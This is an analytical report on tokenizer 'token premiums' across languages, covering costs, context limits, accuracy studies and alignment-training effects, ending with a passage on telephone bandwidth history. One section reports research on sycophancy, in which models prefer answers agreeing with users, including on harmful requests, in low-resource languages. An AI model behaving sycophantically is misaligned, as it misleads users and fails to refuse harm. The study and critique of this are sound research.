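The same paper gave the first broad picture of token premiums. Petrov and colleagues ran 17 tokenizers on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences translated into 200 languages. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, the Portuguese text took 1.48 times as many tokens as the English, the Standard Arabic 3.04 times as many and the Shan 15.05 times as many.

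Even tokenizers built for other languages often encoded English fairly efficiently. With the tokenizer of CamemBERT, a French model, English needed 1.20 times as many tokens as French, while Catalan, which is much closer to French, needed 1.59 times as many. A tokenizer for German needed 1.35 times as many tokens for English as for standard German, but 1.38 to 1.59 times as many for Swiss German dialects. This is probably because documents in other languages contain a lot of English.

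Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, ran standard language tasks in 22 languages through OpenAI's commercial service. Summarising news articles in Telugu or Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English, and they estimated a gap of almost five times for many Indian languages. The model's window held only 4,096 tokens, so most Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one worked example in the prompt, although such examples improved the results in most languages where they fit. The languages with the highest costs also tended to be spoken by people who could least afford the service.

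These figures are now history. Models have far larger windows, and OpenAI has replaced the tokenizer that both teams tested.

### What the 2026 audits found

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, repeated the measurement for nine public tokenizers and every Indian language in FLORES-200, a total of 25 combinations of language and script. The table shows the premiums for six of them. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and the two Sarvam models come from Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages.

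| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Marathi (Devanagari) | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 4.36 | 1.66 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 11.78 | 1.81 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the premium fell in 24 of the 25 cases. Hindi's dropped from 4.78 to 1.57 and Odia's from 12.48 to 5.01, but Odia still takes almost three times as many tokens as Bengali for the same text. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 128,000-token window of Odia holds about as much content as 25,500 tokens of English.

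Santali's premium rose from 12.76 to 13.72, mostly because the new tokenizer needs about 6 percent more tokens for the Santali text. It also needs about 1 percent fewer for English, which slightly raises every language's premium. Santali's Ol Chiki alphabet doesn't make such a high premium unavoidable, since Sarvam-30B's tokenizer has a premium of only 1.81 for the same sentences.

Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, so these premiums do not apply to every speaker. On GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi in Latin letters took 40 percent of the tokens that the same text took in Devanagari, and for Telugu the figure was 25 percent. People in effect paid extra to use their own script. That penalty has mostly gone on GPT-4o's tokenizer, and Hindi now takes 8 percent more tokens in Latin letters than in Devanagari.

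*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) covered 20 African languages, 19 of them on the main test text. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the median premium was 1.88. The highest was 8.92, for text in N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa. Bambara, a Manding language, had a premium of 1.98 when written in Latin letters.

However, Somide's premium is not the one defined above. It compares tokens per word (fertility) instead of total tokens, so that

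Somide's premium = P(L) × (words in the English text / words in the text in L).

The two agree only if the translation has as many words as the original. Suppose an English sentence has ten words and 12 tokens, and its translation into a language with long words has five words and 12 tokens. Both sentences cost the same, but the translation has twice as many tokens per word, so Somide's method gives a premium of 2. For a language that uses many short words, the method makes the premium look too low. Petrov and colleagues had warned in 2023 that words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages, and that some languages have no clear word boundaries.

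The difference can be large. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted total tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On the same tokenizer, it found 6.8 for Amharic, close to Somide's 7.36, but 3.14 for Yoruba, well above Somide's 1.85. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found 2.37 for Yoruba in explanations of Python errors, even though code and error names stayed in English, which should lower the premium. The three Yoruba figures come from different texts, and the text in this last study was machine-translated, so word counts may not explain the whole difference. But Yoruba does use many short words, and both figures based on total tokens are higher than Somide's.

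So the median of 1.88 is a decent measure of how finely the tokenizer splits African words, but a poor guide to what anyone would pay. Somide estimates that a large Amharic chat service would cost $1.35 million a year, compared with $183,000 in English, but this is also a poor guide to cost because it assumes that both languages need the same number of words.

Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, also counted tokens per word and found that, averaged over six tokenizers, English needed 1.23 and Greek and Maltese about 3.1. Finnish needed 2.99, but Finnish words carry more information than English words, so this comparison overstates its disadvantage. Differences between tokenizers on the same language are easier to interpret because the words are the same each time. Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with Meta's Llama 4 and 5.73 with Alibaba's Qwen3.

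Languages with a lot of text on the web can have premiums too. In *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), Serval counted the total tokens in 1,997 news sentences and found French premiums between 1.31 and 1.58 on seven widely used tokenizers. Part of the premium arose because the French translations had 18 percent more characters than the English originals. The rest came from using more tokens per character, ranging from 11 percent more with the tokenizer of the French company Mistral to 33 percent more with Llama 3's. Simplified Chinese had a lower premium than French on six of the seven tokenizers.

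### The monthly bill for a support bot

To turn premiums into money, Arimbur and colleagues imagined a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. Each chat, if held in English, has 800 tokens of input and 400 tokens of output. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The English bill is then

80 million × $2.50 per million + 40 million × $10 per million = $200 + $400 = $600,

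or INR 56,640 at the exchange rate of November 5, 2026. Multiplying by the premium gives INR 89,145 for Hindi, INR 102,829 for Marathi and INR 283,601 for Odia.

The estimate uses invented chat lengths. It also assumes that the bot answers in the customer's language and that the premium from FLORES carries over to complaints about late parcels. The prices are list prices, without the discounts that providers give for reusing a stored prompt or sending requests in batches.

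Real bots also usually receive a long set of instructions with every request, and developers often write these in English. Such instructions cost the same whatever language the customer uses. If the instructions took 2,000 tokens per chat, they would add $500 to each monthly bill. English would then cost $1,100 a month and Odia about $3,500, so the ratio would fall from 5.0 to 3.2, but Odia would still cost about $2,400 more.

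Pricing can also push the cost ratio above the token premium. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 200,000 tokens and $4 beyond that. Serval simulated an assistant that resends the entire conversation at every turn, with each turn adding text that takes 5,000 tokens in English. With a French premium of 1.41, the higher price applies to the French conversation from turn 29 and to the English one from turn 41. In the twelve turns between, French costs 2.8 times as much per turn as English. The cumulative French surcharge rises from 41 percent to a peak of 112 percent, then falls to 51 percent by turn 80. Serval again assumed no discount for stored prompts, so these numbers are closer to a worst case than to a typical bill.

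### Are cheaper models a better answer?

One could argue that token premiums matter less than the choice of model, because prices per token differ more between models than premiums do between languages. The support bot's English chats cost about 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, which uses the same tokenizer as Sarvam-30B. In Odia, the bot costs about INR 283,600 a month on GPT-4o, 37,900 on DeepSeek's cheaper model and 5,100 on Sarvam 105B. If OpenAI eliminated the Odia premium, the company would save 80 percent, compared with 98 percent from switching to Sarvam 105B.

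I think this argument would be decisive for a company choosing a supplier if the cheap model answered equally well in Odia, but Arimbur and colleagues did not test that.

 

The argument is weaker support for the claim that the premium is harmless. English-speaking customers can switch to cheaper models too, and on DeepSeek's model the Odia bot still costs 5.6 times as much as the English one. A lower price also doesn't fit more text into the context window or shorten the waiting time.

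Changing the unit of billing has similar limits. Petrov and colleagues considered charging by the character, as one Google service did in 2023, but Burmese needs about four times as many characters as Cantonese for the same content. A provider could instead calculate bills with a second, fairer tokenizer and leave the model's own tokenizer in place. That would equalise prices without retraining the model, but text in some languages would still fill the context window sooner and take longer to process.

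### English as the yardstick

The premium compares every language with English. That choice of baseline matters a great deal when comparing tokenizers, because a tokenizer that uses more tokens for English will have lower premiums even if it uses no fewer tokens for other languages. It hardly matters within a single tokenizer. Dividing by the Hindi token count instead would shrink all the premiums by the same factor, and Odia would still need 2.9 times as many tokens as Bengali on GPT-4o's tokenizer.

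Serval showed this by training small tokenizers on different mixtures of French and English. Raising the share of French from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17, mostly by shortening French text. Going from a quarter to three quarters shortened French text by only another 2.3 percent and lengthened English text by 3.8 percent. With the most French in the mixture, the premium fell to about 0.74, largely because English text got longer.

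Sarvam-1's premium for Marathi is just 1.07, partly because it needs 17 percent more tokens for English than GPT-4o does. Measured against GPT-4o's English count, its Marathi premium is 1.25. That is still far lower than GPT-4o's 1.82, so Marathi speakers benefit.

Sarvam-1's tokenizer serves Urdu speakers much worse than Hindi speakers. The two languages are close enough that their speakers can usually hold a conversation, but Urdu uses the Arabic script, and its token premium is 7.41, compared with 1.14 for Hindi. The premium for Urdu is only 1.66 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which was made by an American company. Changing the reference population helped the people in the new one and hurt some of those outside it, including millions of Indians. Sarvam's later tokenizer has almost four times as many entries and lowers the premium for Urdu to 1.53, while the premium for Marathi rises to 1.39.

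The same problem weakens a surprising result in *Inherited Weights*. Câmara reports that Tucano, a Brazilian tokenizer built from Portuguese, has lower premiums than six global tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South, including Guarani and Quechua. But Tucano's premiums are token counts divided by its own English count, which is probably high because the tokenizer was built from Portuguese. Lower premiums therefore don't establish that Tucano uses fewer tokens for Guarani text. Comparing the raw counts would show whether it does.

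### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost?

In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost and time of training. They estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B would cost $420 million instead of $105 million if a language required twice as many tokens as English, and $2.6 billion if it required five times as many.

The claim starts from a correct premise. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which in its standard form compares each token with the others in the text, so doubling the tokens quadruples the comparisons. *Removable and Irreducible* (2026) states the rule for attention alone: k times the tokens require k² times the attention computation. The other parts of the model process each token separately, and their cost only doubles. If attention accounts for a share s of the computation on the English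 text, then k times as many tokens multiply the total by

(1 − s) × k + s × k².

If attention's share of the original computation, s, is 10 percent, doubling the tokens multiplies the total computation by 2.2, and using five times as many tokens multiplies it by 7, not 25. For k times as many tokens, the factor approaches k² only when attention takes up nearly all the computation, as it can with extremely long texts.

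For training, even this formula usually overstates the increase, because developers normally cut the training text into pieces of a fixed number of tokens. Twice as many tokens then make twice as many pieces of the same length, so the attention computation doubles, like the rest of the computation. The fourfold figure is therefore wrong for training, the case to which Lundin and colleagues apply it. In their own table, the price of using a finished model only doubles when the token count doubles, and the processing times that Petrov and colleagues measured rose linearly with the number of tokens. For most users, a premium of 2 roughly doubles the bill.

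### Have newer tokenizers narrowed the gaps?

Newer tokenizers have mostly narrowed the gaps between languages. OpenAI's tokenizer change helped nearly all the Indian languages, and Somide's data show similar progress in Africa. The average African premium fell from 3.31 on GPT-4's tokenizer to 2.70 on GPT-5's. Between Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 it fell from 3.27 to 2.46, and for the two languages in the Ethiopic script, Amharic and Tigrinya, it fell from 9.26 to 3.24. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest average of the 11 tokenizers, at 2.38. Word counts are less of a problem in these comparisons because they cancel out when two tokenizers process the same text.

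Like Santali, N'Ko did not benefit from this progress. Its premium rose from 8.82 to 8.92 at OpenAI and from 8.82 to 8.86 at Meta. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, but its premium for N'Ko is still 8.73, compared with 5.96 for Qwen3, which has 152,000 entries. A larger vocabulary evidently does little for a script unless some of the new entries are in that script.

Other developers have not changed their tokenizers. Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 models split ordinary text exactly as V3 did, and Serval found identical token counts for Mistral's older and current models. Neither audit covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

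Anthropic's new tokenizer narrows the gap between French and English, but partly because it splits all text more finely, so English takes more tokens too. Serval measured a French premium of 1.45 for the tokenizer that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 share, down from about 1.57 for the older Haiku 4.5. The English news sentences took 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 on the other tokenizers, and the French ones took 122,000, compared with 71,000 on Mistral's. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also found finer splitting in Claude 4.7 and 4.8, which average 3.1 characters of English per token, while other models average 4.2 to 4.8.

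## Whether tokenization changes a model's accuracy and behaviour

Languages that need many tokens usually also have little text on the web, so when a model answers badly in one of them, the cause may be the tokenizer, the shortage of training text, or both. A high token count automatically raises the bill, but it doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. The best evidence that it can make them worse comes from experiments that change the tokenizer while keeping the training text the same, and from a study that found a way to do nearly the same within a single model.

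### A cut-off in the vocabulary

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, asked how much the probability of a string such as "hello" would change if the vocabulary had no token for it. Comparing words that have their own token with words that don't would confuse tokenization with frequency, because the first group is mostly common words and the second mostly rare ones. The same word can't be compared with and without its own token in a single model, because the model has trained on only one version.

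Their solution uses the fact that BPE adds tokens in a ranked order, and that developers cut the list off at a fairly arbitrary number, such as 32,000. Strings just above and just below the cut-off are about equally frequent, much as pupils who barely pass an exam are about as able as those who barely fail. If the model still predicts the first group much better, having a token is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It takes four steps:

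1. Run BPE well past the cut-off to find out which tokens would have come next.
2. Train a language model with only the tokens before the cut-off.
3. For each string near the cut-off, average the log-probability that the model gives it in the places where it occurs in new text. If the string has no token of its own, multiply the probabilities of its pieces.
4. Fit the equation: average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × W. Here f is a straight line, W is 1 for strings with their own token and 0 for the others, and ψ is the jump at the cut-off.

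In an English model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside it. These are probabilities of about 1 in 2,250 and 1 in 40,000, which differ by a factor of a little over 17. The factor was about 2.7 in a model with 850 million parameters and similar in one with 340 million. More training did not remove the gap, which in the small model shrank sharply during the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew again.

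Lesci and colleagues also prove that splitting a word into several tokens wouldn't change its probability in a perfect model. Suppose "hello" should have a probability of 1 percent at some point in a text. A perfect model without a "hello" token might give "he" 2 percent and then "llo" 50 percent, which multiply to 1 percent. The gap arises because real models learn imperfectly and start far from the right answer. An untrained model that gives 32,000 tokens equal chances assigns a one-token string a probability of 1/32,000, but a two-token string only the square of that.

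The factor of 17 is an average over places where the string occurs, so it does not mean that the model writes the word 17 times too rarely. The model may instead be placing some of the word's probability in the wrong contexts. The estimate also covers only English strings near the cut-off, each one or two tokens long. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the same effect may make models less likely to produce text in languages whose text is split into long token sequences. This is plausible, but they did not test other languages.

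### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

For *TokSuite*, researchers trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture and the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text, but with fourteen existing tokenizers. They then asked 40 easy questions, such as the capital of France, and had native speakers alter them in ways that occur in real typing. People type Turkish on English keyboards, for instance, write Chinese in Latin letters, or leave out accents. The researchers measured how much of its accuracy each model lost:

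loss = (accuracy on the original questions − accuracy on the altered ones) / accuracy on the original questions.

Loss is measured as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent correct is a loss of 0.25. Average losses ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the tokenizer. Typos and similar noise caused losses of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. For example, when the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count") contains a spacing error, the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The last two are also the Turkish words for "moon" and "heat".

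Decorative Unicode letters caused the largest average loss, 0.53. The loss was only 0.11 with XGLM's tokenizer, because it first converts such letters to ordinary ones. Its developers gained this robustness by discarding information, so a model with this tokenizer cannot write decorative letters.

TokenMonster, the tokenizer with the smallest average drop in accuracy, has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English text. The researchers speculate that it did well because it splits a word more consistently, whether or not the word has a capital letter or a space in front. However, its model was also less accurate on the original questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall before reaching the level of guessing.

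*TokSuite* concludes that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size, but its results give this only limited support. Models using Llama 3.2's tokenizer lost 0.26 with 300 million parameters, 0.26 with a billion and 0.22 with 7 billion. Thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers had losses between 0.22 and 0.27, so moving to the largest model helped almost as much as swapping the worst of those thirteen for the best. A fairer conclusion is that a bigger model does not eliminate the problem. The modest gains in much larger commercial-scale models also suggest this.

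Models that differ only in their tokenizer can be trained on equal numbers of tokens or equal amounts of text, but not both. The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. They therefore retrained four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on the original questions but did not explain the differences in robustness.

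In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokenizers, nearly all custom-built with about 128,000 entries. The main measure was bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text. Lower is better, and the unit does not depend on the tokenizer. Meister compared tokenizers on the same language, so differences between languages in training data could not explain the result. When a tokenizer's fertility was one standard deviation higher, the model needed 0.018 more bits per byte, a clear effect but only about 1.5 percent of the total. Accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

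These experiments compared tokenizers that a sensible developer might use, and all 31 languages were in the models' training data, so they don't show how much a speaker of Santali loses when a tokenizer has hardly any entries for the Ol Chiki alphabet.

The ranking of tokenizers depended heavily on the test text. One tokenizer, trained on English and five other widely used languages, had one of the best scores on the usual validation set, which was mostly English, so a developer who looked only at that score would have picked it. The ordering reversed when the test covered all 31 languages, 25 of which were missing from that tokenizer's training text.

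One parity-aware tokenizer had the most equal token counts across languages in the main comparison, but its model was among the worst of those with BPE tokenizers trained on the same mix. Meister suggests, but has not tested, that the model saw the new vocabulary entries for small languages too rarely to learn them well, because its training text was so uneven across languages. If so, developers who equalise token counts also need to add training text in those languages.

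Fragmentation can even seem to help. When Meister tested 215 languages, 184 of them absent from the training data of both the tokenizers and the models, higher fertility went with better predictions. The likely reason is that the model predicts less confidently from single bytes, while a longer token learned from another language leads it to make confident but wrong predictions. This is useful to know about unfamiliar languages, but it doesn't justify fragmenting the languages a product is meant to serve.

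Some of the differences between tokenizers were also due to chance. Meister retrained five configurations with different random seeds and found that scores varied by about 0.001 bits per byte. The twenty best validation scores spanned only 0.007, and most adjacent scores differed by less than a change of seed could produce.

### Does better compression make a better model?

Tokenizer developers often try to compress text into as few tokens as possible. In 2024, Schmidt and colleagues varied several parts of the tokenizer and found no relationship between compression and performance. Arnett and colleagues point out that those experiments covered only English. Goldman, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Tokenization*, found that better compression did correlate with better performance, especially in smaller models and in tasks that require writing text. They varied compression by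 training BPE tokenizers on different amounts of text, from a million documents to none. With no training documents, the tokenizer splits text into characters.

*Compute Optimal Tokenization* offers a way to reconcile the two results. In its experiments, performance improved with compression up to a point and then got worse. A comparison between a character tokenizer and a well-trained one would mostly cover the range where more compression helps. Several good English tokenizers could all lie near the peak, where small changes in compression barely affect performance.

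The same paper finds that common tokenizers usually compress languages with little data less than would be best for the model. Reducing token counts for these languages is therefore more likely to help, and Schmidt and colleagues' result for English is weak evidence about Khmer. This fits an older experiment by Rust and colleagues. Meister reports that, in 2021, they found that replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one made for a single language improved results on nearly all tasks. The effect was about as large as that of differences in the language's share of the training data.

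### Accuracy in African languages

Lundin and colleagues compared fertility with accuracy in 16 African languages. Their test, AfriMMLU, has 9,000 multiple-choice questions on five subjects. For each of ten models and each subject, they fitted a line across the languages:

accuracy = a + b × (tokens per word).

All 50 values of b were negative, so accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word. Twenty-four were statistically significant, and 12 remained significant after a correction for the two or three that would be expected to appear so by chance in 50 tests. Among those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. The steepest line was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, while DeepSeek R1 on general facts showed almost no relationship.

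The fifty negative slopes are not independent, because every regression uses the same languages and the models' tokenizers tend to split the same ones badly. A few languages with long token sequences and poor results could therefore make every slope more negative. Tokens per word also rises with the length of a language's words.

Training data is a bigger problem, as Lundin and colleagues acknowledge. A shortage of training text raises fertility and also lowers accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if splitting words did no harm. The regressions therefore cannot show how much of the 8 to 18.5 points comes from the tokenizer.

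Comparing two DeepSeek models suggests that training matters a lot. The African languages trailed English by 34.4 points on DeepSeek V3 but by 22.9 on R1, which was trained to reason step by step. Both come from the same base model, so the tokenizer probably doesn't explain why the gap is smaller on R1.

### Pronouns, names and dialects in English

Researchers can study the effect of splitting words without comparing languages. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) examined English neopronouns such as "xe", which some people use instead of "he" or "she". BPE usually keeps "him" and "her" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em". Those pieces also occur in many unrelated words, which may make it harder for a model to learn that together they form a pronoun.

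In the test, the model reads which pronouns a person uses and must then choose the right one for a sentence about them. The smallest version of Pythia, an open model, has 70 million parameters. It chose correctly 97 percent of the time for "he" but less than 1 percent of the time for "xe". Ovalle and colleagues then trained two copies of this model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced 10 percent of the pronouns with forms of "xe". One copy kept the original tokenizer, and the other got a new token for each form.

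| Model with 70 million parameters | "he" correct | "she" correct | "xe" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% |
| Further training, original tokens | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% |
| Further training, whole-word tokens | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% |

Both copies trained on the same biographies, so the difference between 14.5 and 37.8 percent is good evidence that tokenization matters. Grammatical mistakes such as "the xem" also fell from 89 percent to 27 percent in the second copy. Whole-word tokens helped in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters too, but they did not close the gap. The model still got "xe" wrong most of the time, and it had seen few neopronouns because its training data contained few.

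First names are harder to study because a rare name usually has more tokens and also appears less often in the training text. An and Rudinger (*Nichelle and Nancy*, 2023) collected 5,748 names from American voter files and confirmed that the names of White people and men are more likely to be a single token. They then placed 686 names in questions about everyday social situations, where changing the name should not change the answer. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent".

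They next tested whether a simple classifier could tell from these error patterns which group a name belonged to. For a fair model, the classifier would be right about half the time. For BERT, a language model from 2018, it was right nearly every time for most pairs of groups. It could separate Black women's names with one token from those with three, and Black women's names from White women's names when all had one token. Token length and demographic associations therefore each had an effect when the other was held constant.

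Perfect separation means that the differences were consistent, not that they were large. An and Rudinger did not fully control for how often each name appears in the training text, so some of the apparent effect of token length may be due to rarity. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2, and all three models are now very old. Further training on questions with evenly distributed names hardly helped, which suggests that the model had learned the associations earlier.

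For dialects, the evidence is mostly correlational. Meister cites a 2025 study by Kanjirangat and colleagues in which the difference in token counts between dialect and standard text predicted performance on tasks that depend on grammar and word forms. Dialect texts that take more tokens may also be rarer in the training data, as with African languages. This matters because models gave the British spellings discussed earlier lower probabilities even when the token counts were equal. Researchers could use Ovalle and colleagues' method here too, by giving common dialect spellings their own tokens in one copy of a model, training both copies on the same dialect text and comparing the results.

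### Do models flatter users more in some languages?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and correct false claims, and much of that training is in English. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how well that training carries over to other languages. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. The study tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, using about 1.1 million prompts on topics from diets to illegal activities.

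The models did not write answers. For each prompt, such as one from a user planning to evade taxes, the researchers supplied one answer that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. They gave each answer y, made up of N tokens, the score

S(y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | the prompt and the earlier tokens),

which is the average log-probability per token. If the agreeing answer had the higher score, it counted as sycophantic. The table shows the results for languages with a lot of data, languages with less, and five "zero-shot" languages that are nearly absent from the usual alignment data: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

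| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that alignment collapses in poorly served languages, partly because of high fertility. Sycophancy rates do rise in these languages, but guessing could explain the increase, since a model that understood nothing and picked at random would score 50 percent. If Llama 3.1 guessed on 43 percent of the zero-shot prompts and behaved on the rest as it does in high-resource languages, its rate would be 0.57 × 24.1 + 0.43 × 50, or about 35 percent, which is what they found. The higher rate in Lao, for example, would then reflect a failure to understand the language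 rather than a tendency to flatter its speakers. This would still be a safety problem, because a model that cannot tell a refusal from an endorsement in Lao cannot be trusted to refuse.

Guessing could also explain why the increase was about the same for harmful and harmless topics. Mistral's rate rose by 28.8 points on safety-critical prompts and by 29.0 on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues treat this as a failure to give dangerous topics extra protection. But if the model is drifting towards 50 percent on everything, the increases should be similar wherever the starting rates are similar.

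Random guessing cannot explain all of the results, because four averages are above 50 percent and some models chose the agreeing answer more than 70 percent of the time on safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao. This could be sycophancy. It could also be a preference for a certain kind of sentence, since the agreeing answers in the published examples all begin with "Yes" and repeat much of the user's wording. Reversing the user's opinion while keeping the same two answers would help to settle this, because a model that picks the same answer either way is not being sycophantic.

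The score also depends on the tokenizer. In this invented example, each answer has the same total log-probability under two tokenizers, but the tokenizers split the answers differently.

| Answer | Total log-probability | Tokens, tokenizer A | Score | Tokens, tokenizer B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | −18 | 9 | −2.0 | 18 | −1.0 |
| Refuses | −24 | 16 | −1.5 | 20 | −1.2 |

The refusal scores higher with tokenizer A and the agreement scores higher with tokenizer B, although the probabilities of the two texts have not changed. If a tokenizer doubled the length of both answers, their order would stay the same. The order can change when it splits the words of one answer more finely than those of the other. *TokSuite* divides by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which would prevent this reversal.

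The evidence that fertility causes the increase is weak as well. Shah and colleagues point to Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, which have more efficient tokenizers for Indian languages and low sycophancy rates in many of them. But they say these models also had alignment data for those languages, so either the tokenizers or the data could explain the low rates. They also measured tokens per word by splitting text at spaces. Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not normally put spaces between words, so a "word" can be a whole phrase, which inflates its token count.

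### Token counts in alignment training

A tokenizer could also affect how well alignment training works in different languages. In a common method, the model writes answers, another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Several settings in this process depend on token counts. Shah and colleagues tested finished models, so their results cannot show whether such settings contributed. The examples below are inferences from how the settings work, not measurements of any model. They use invented numbers and a token premium of 5, about that of Odia on GPT-4o's tokenizer.

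Some developers subtract a small amount from an answer's score for every token, because scoring programs tend to give long-winded answers higher scores. If the penalty is 0.0005 per token, for example, a full answer loses more points than a short one.

| Answer | Score before penalty | Tokens in English | Final score | Tokens in Odia | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 400 | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.00 |
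| Short | 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 500 | 0.45 |

Training would favour the full answer in English and the short one in Odia, even though nobody had decided that Odia speakers should get less detailed help.

A limit on output length could do more harm. Suppose training cuts off every answer at 1,000 tokens. A 600-token English answer fits, but if its Odia equivalent takes 3,000 tokens, it loses its last two thirds. If unfinished answers also score zero, the scores don't show which full-length Odia answers were good. The model could learn to write shorter Odia answers, or learn very little from its training in Odia.

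With a *KL penalty*, it is less clear which language would suffer. This penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, by comparing the probabilities that the new and old versions give to an answer. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of an answer by 2, whether it takes 100 tokens in English or 500 in Odia. If the software adds up the differences over all the tokens, the total is 2 in both languages, and a weight of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.2. If it averages over tokens and uses a weight of 10, the penalty is still 0.2 in English but only 0.04 in Odia. The Odia answers could then drift further from the original model, which could make them better or worse.

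Adding up the differences is fair in this example only because the total change is the same in both languages. If every token drifted by 0.02, the total would be 2 in English and 10 in Odia, and with a weight of 0.1 the penalties would be 0.2 and 1.0. Training would then hold Odia back. Which case is more realistic depends on how models change during training.

When developers train a model on example answers, they often average the error over all the tokens in a batch, which can also give more influence to languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. If a batch contained one English answer of 100 tokens and the same answer in Odia at 500 tokens, Odia would get five sixths of the weight. That might unintentionally make up for part of the shortage of Odia examples.

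Developers could avoid some of these differences by dividing each token count by the language's premium before applying a penalty or a limit. To test this, they could train two copies of a model, one with the adjustment and one without, and compare how long and accurate their answers are in each language and how often they refuse.

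## Telephone bandwidth and audio codecs

A telephone line permanently removes part of the speaker's voice, whereas software can normally restore a text from its tokens. One limit is the *sampling rate*, the number of times per second that a converter measures the sound wave. A converter needs more than two measurements per cycle to capture a tone, so digital telephony, which takes 8,000 measurements a second, can only represent frequencies below 4,000 hertz. Without a filter, a 5,000-hertz tone would produce the same measurements as a 3,000-hertz tone, so the equipment removes high frequencies before measuring the sound.

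*Bandwidth* is the difference between the lowest and highest frequencies a channel carries. The telephone band runs from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, a bandwidth of 3,100 hertz, according to the University of Baltimore's *Telephone Bandwidth is Limited*. The upper limit removes much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f". The lower limit removes the fundamental frequency, which sets a voice's pitch, for most men and many women. Callers still perceive the pitch from the harmonics, which are multiples of the fundamental.

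### How Bell chose the band

The first telephone line between New York and San Francisco opened in 1915 with a bandwidth of about 900 hertz. Bell's engineers widened the band as circuits became cheaper. W. H. Martin wrote in the Bell System Technical Journal (1930) that the target for new circuits was about 250 to 2,750 hertz.

The upper limit came partly from articulation tests, in which someone reads out syllables and listeners write down what they hear. Fletcher and Galt recall that these tests let engineers measure separately how much each defect in a telephone reduced intelligibility. On a nearly ideal, noiseless circuit, listeners got 70 percent of syllables right when the circuit stopped at 2,000 hertz, 87 percent at 3,000 and 97 percent with no upper limit. On ordinary telephones, raising the limit from 2,000 to 2,750 hertz achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement. Beyond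 that, callers asked each other to repeat things only slightly less often, and the wider band also let in more noise. Martin knew that another thousand hertz or more would improve consonants such as "s" and "f" on better telephones, but considered the extension unjustified at the time. Frequencies below 400 hertz hardly affected intelligibility, so the lower limit was set to keep voices reasonably natural.

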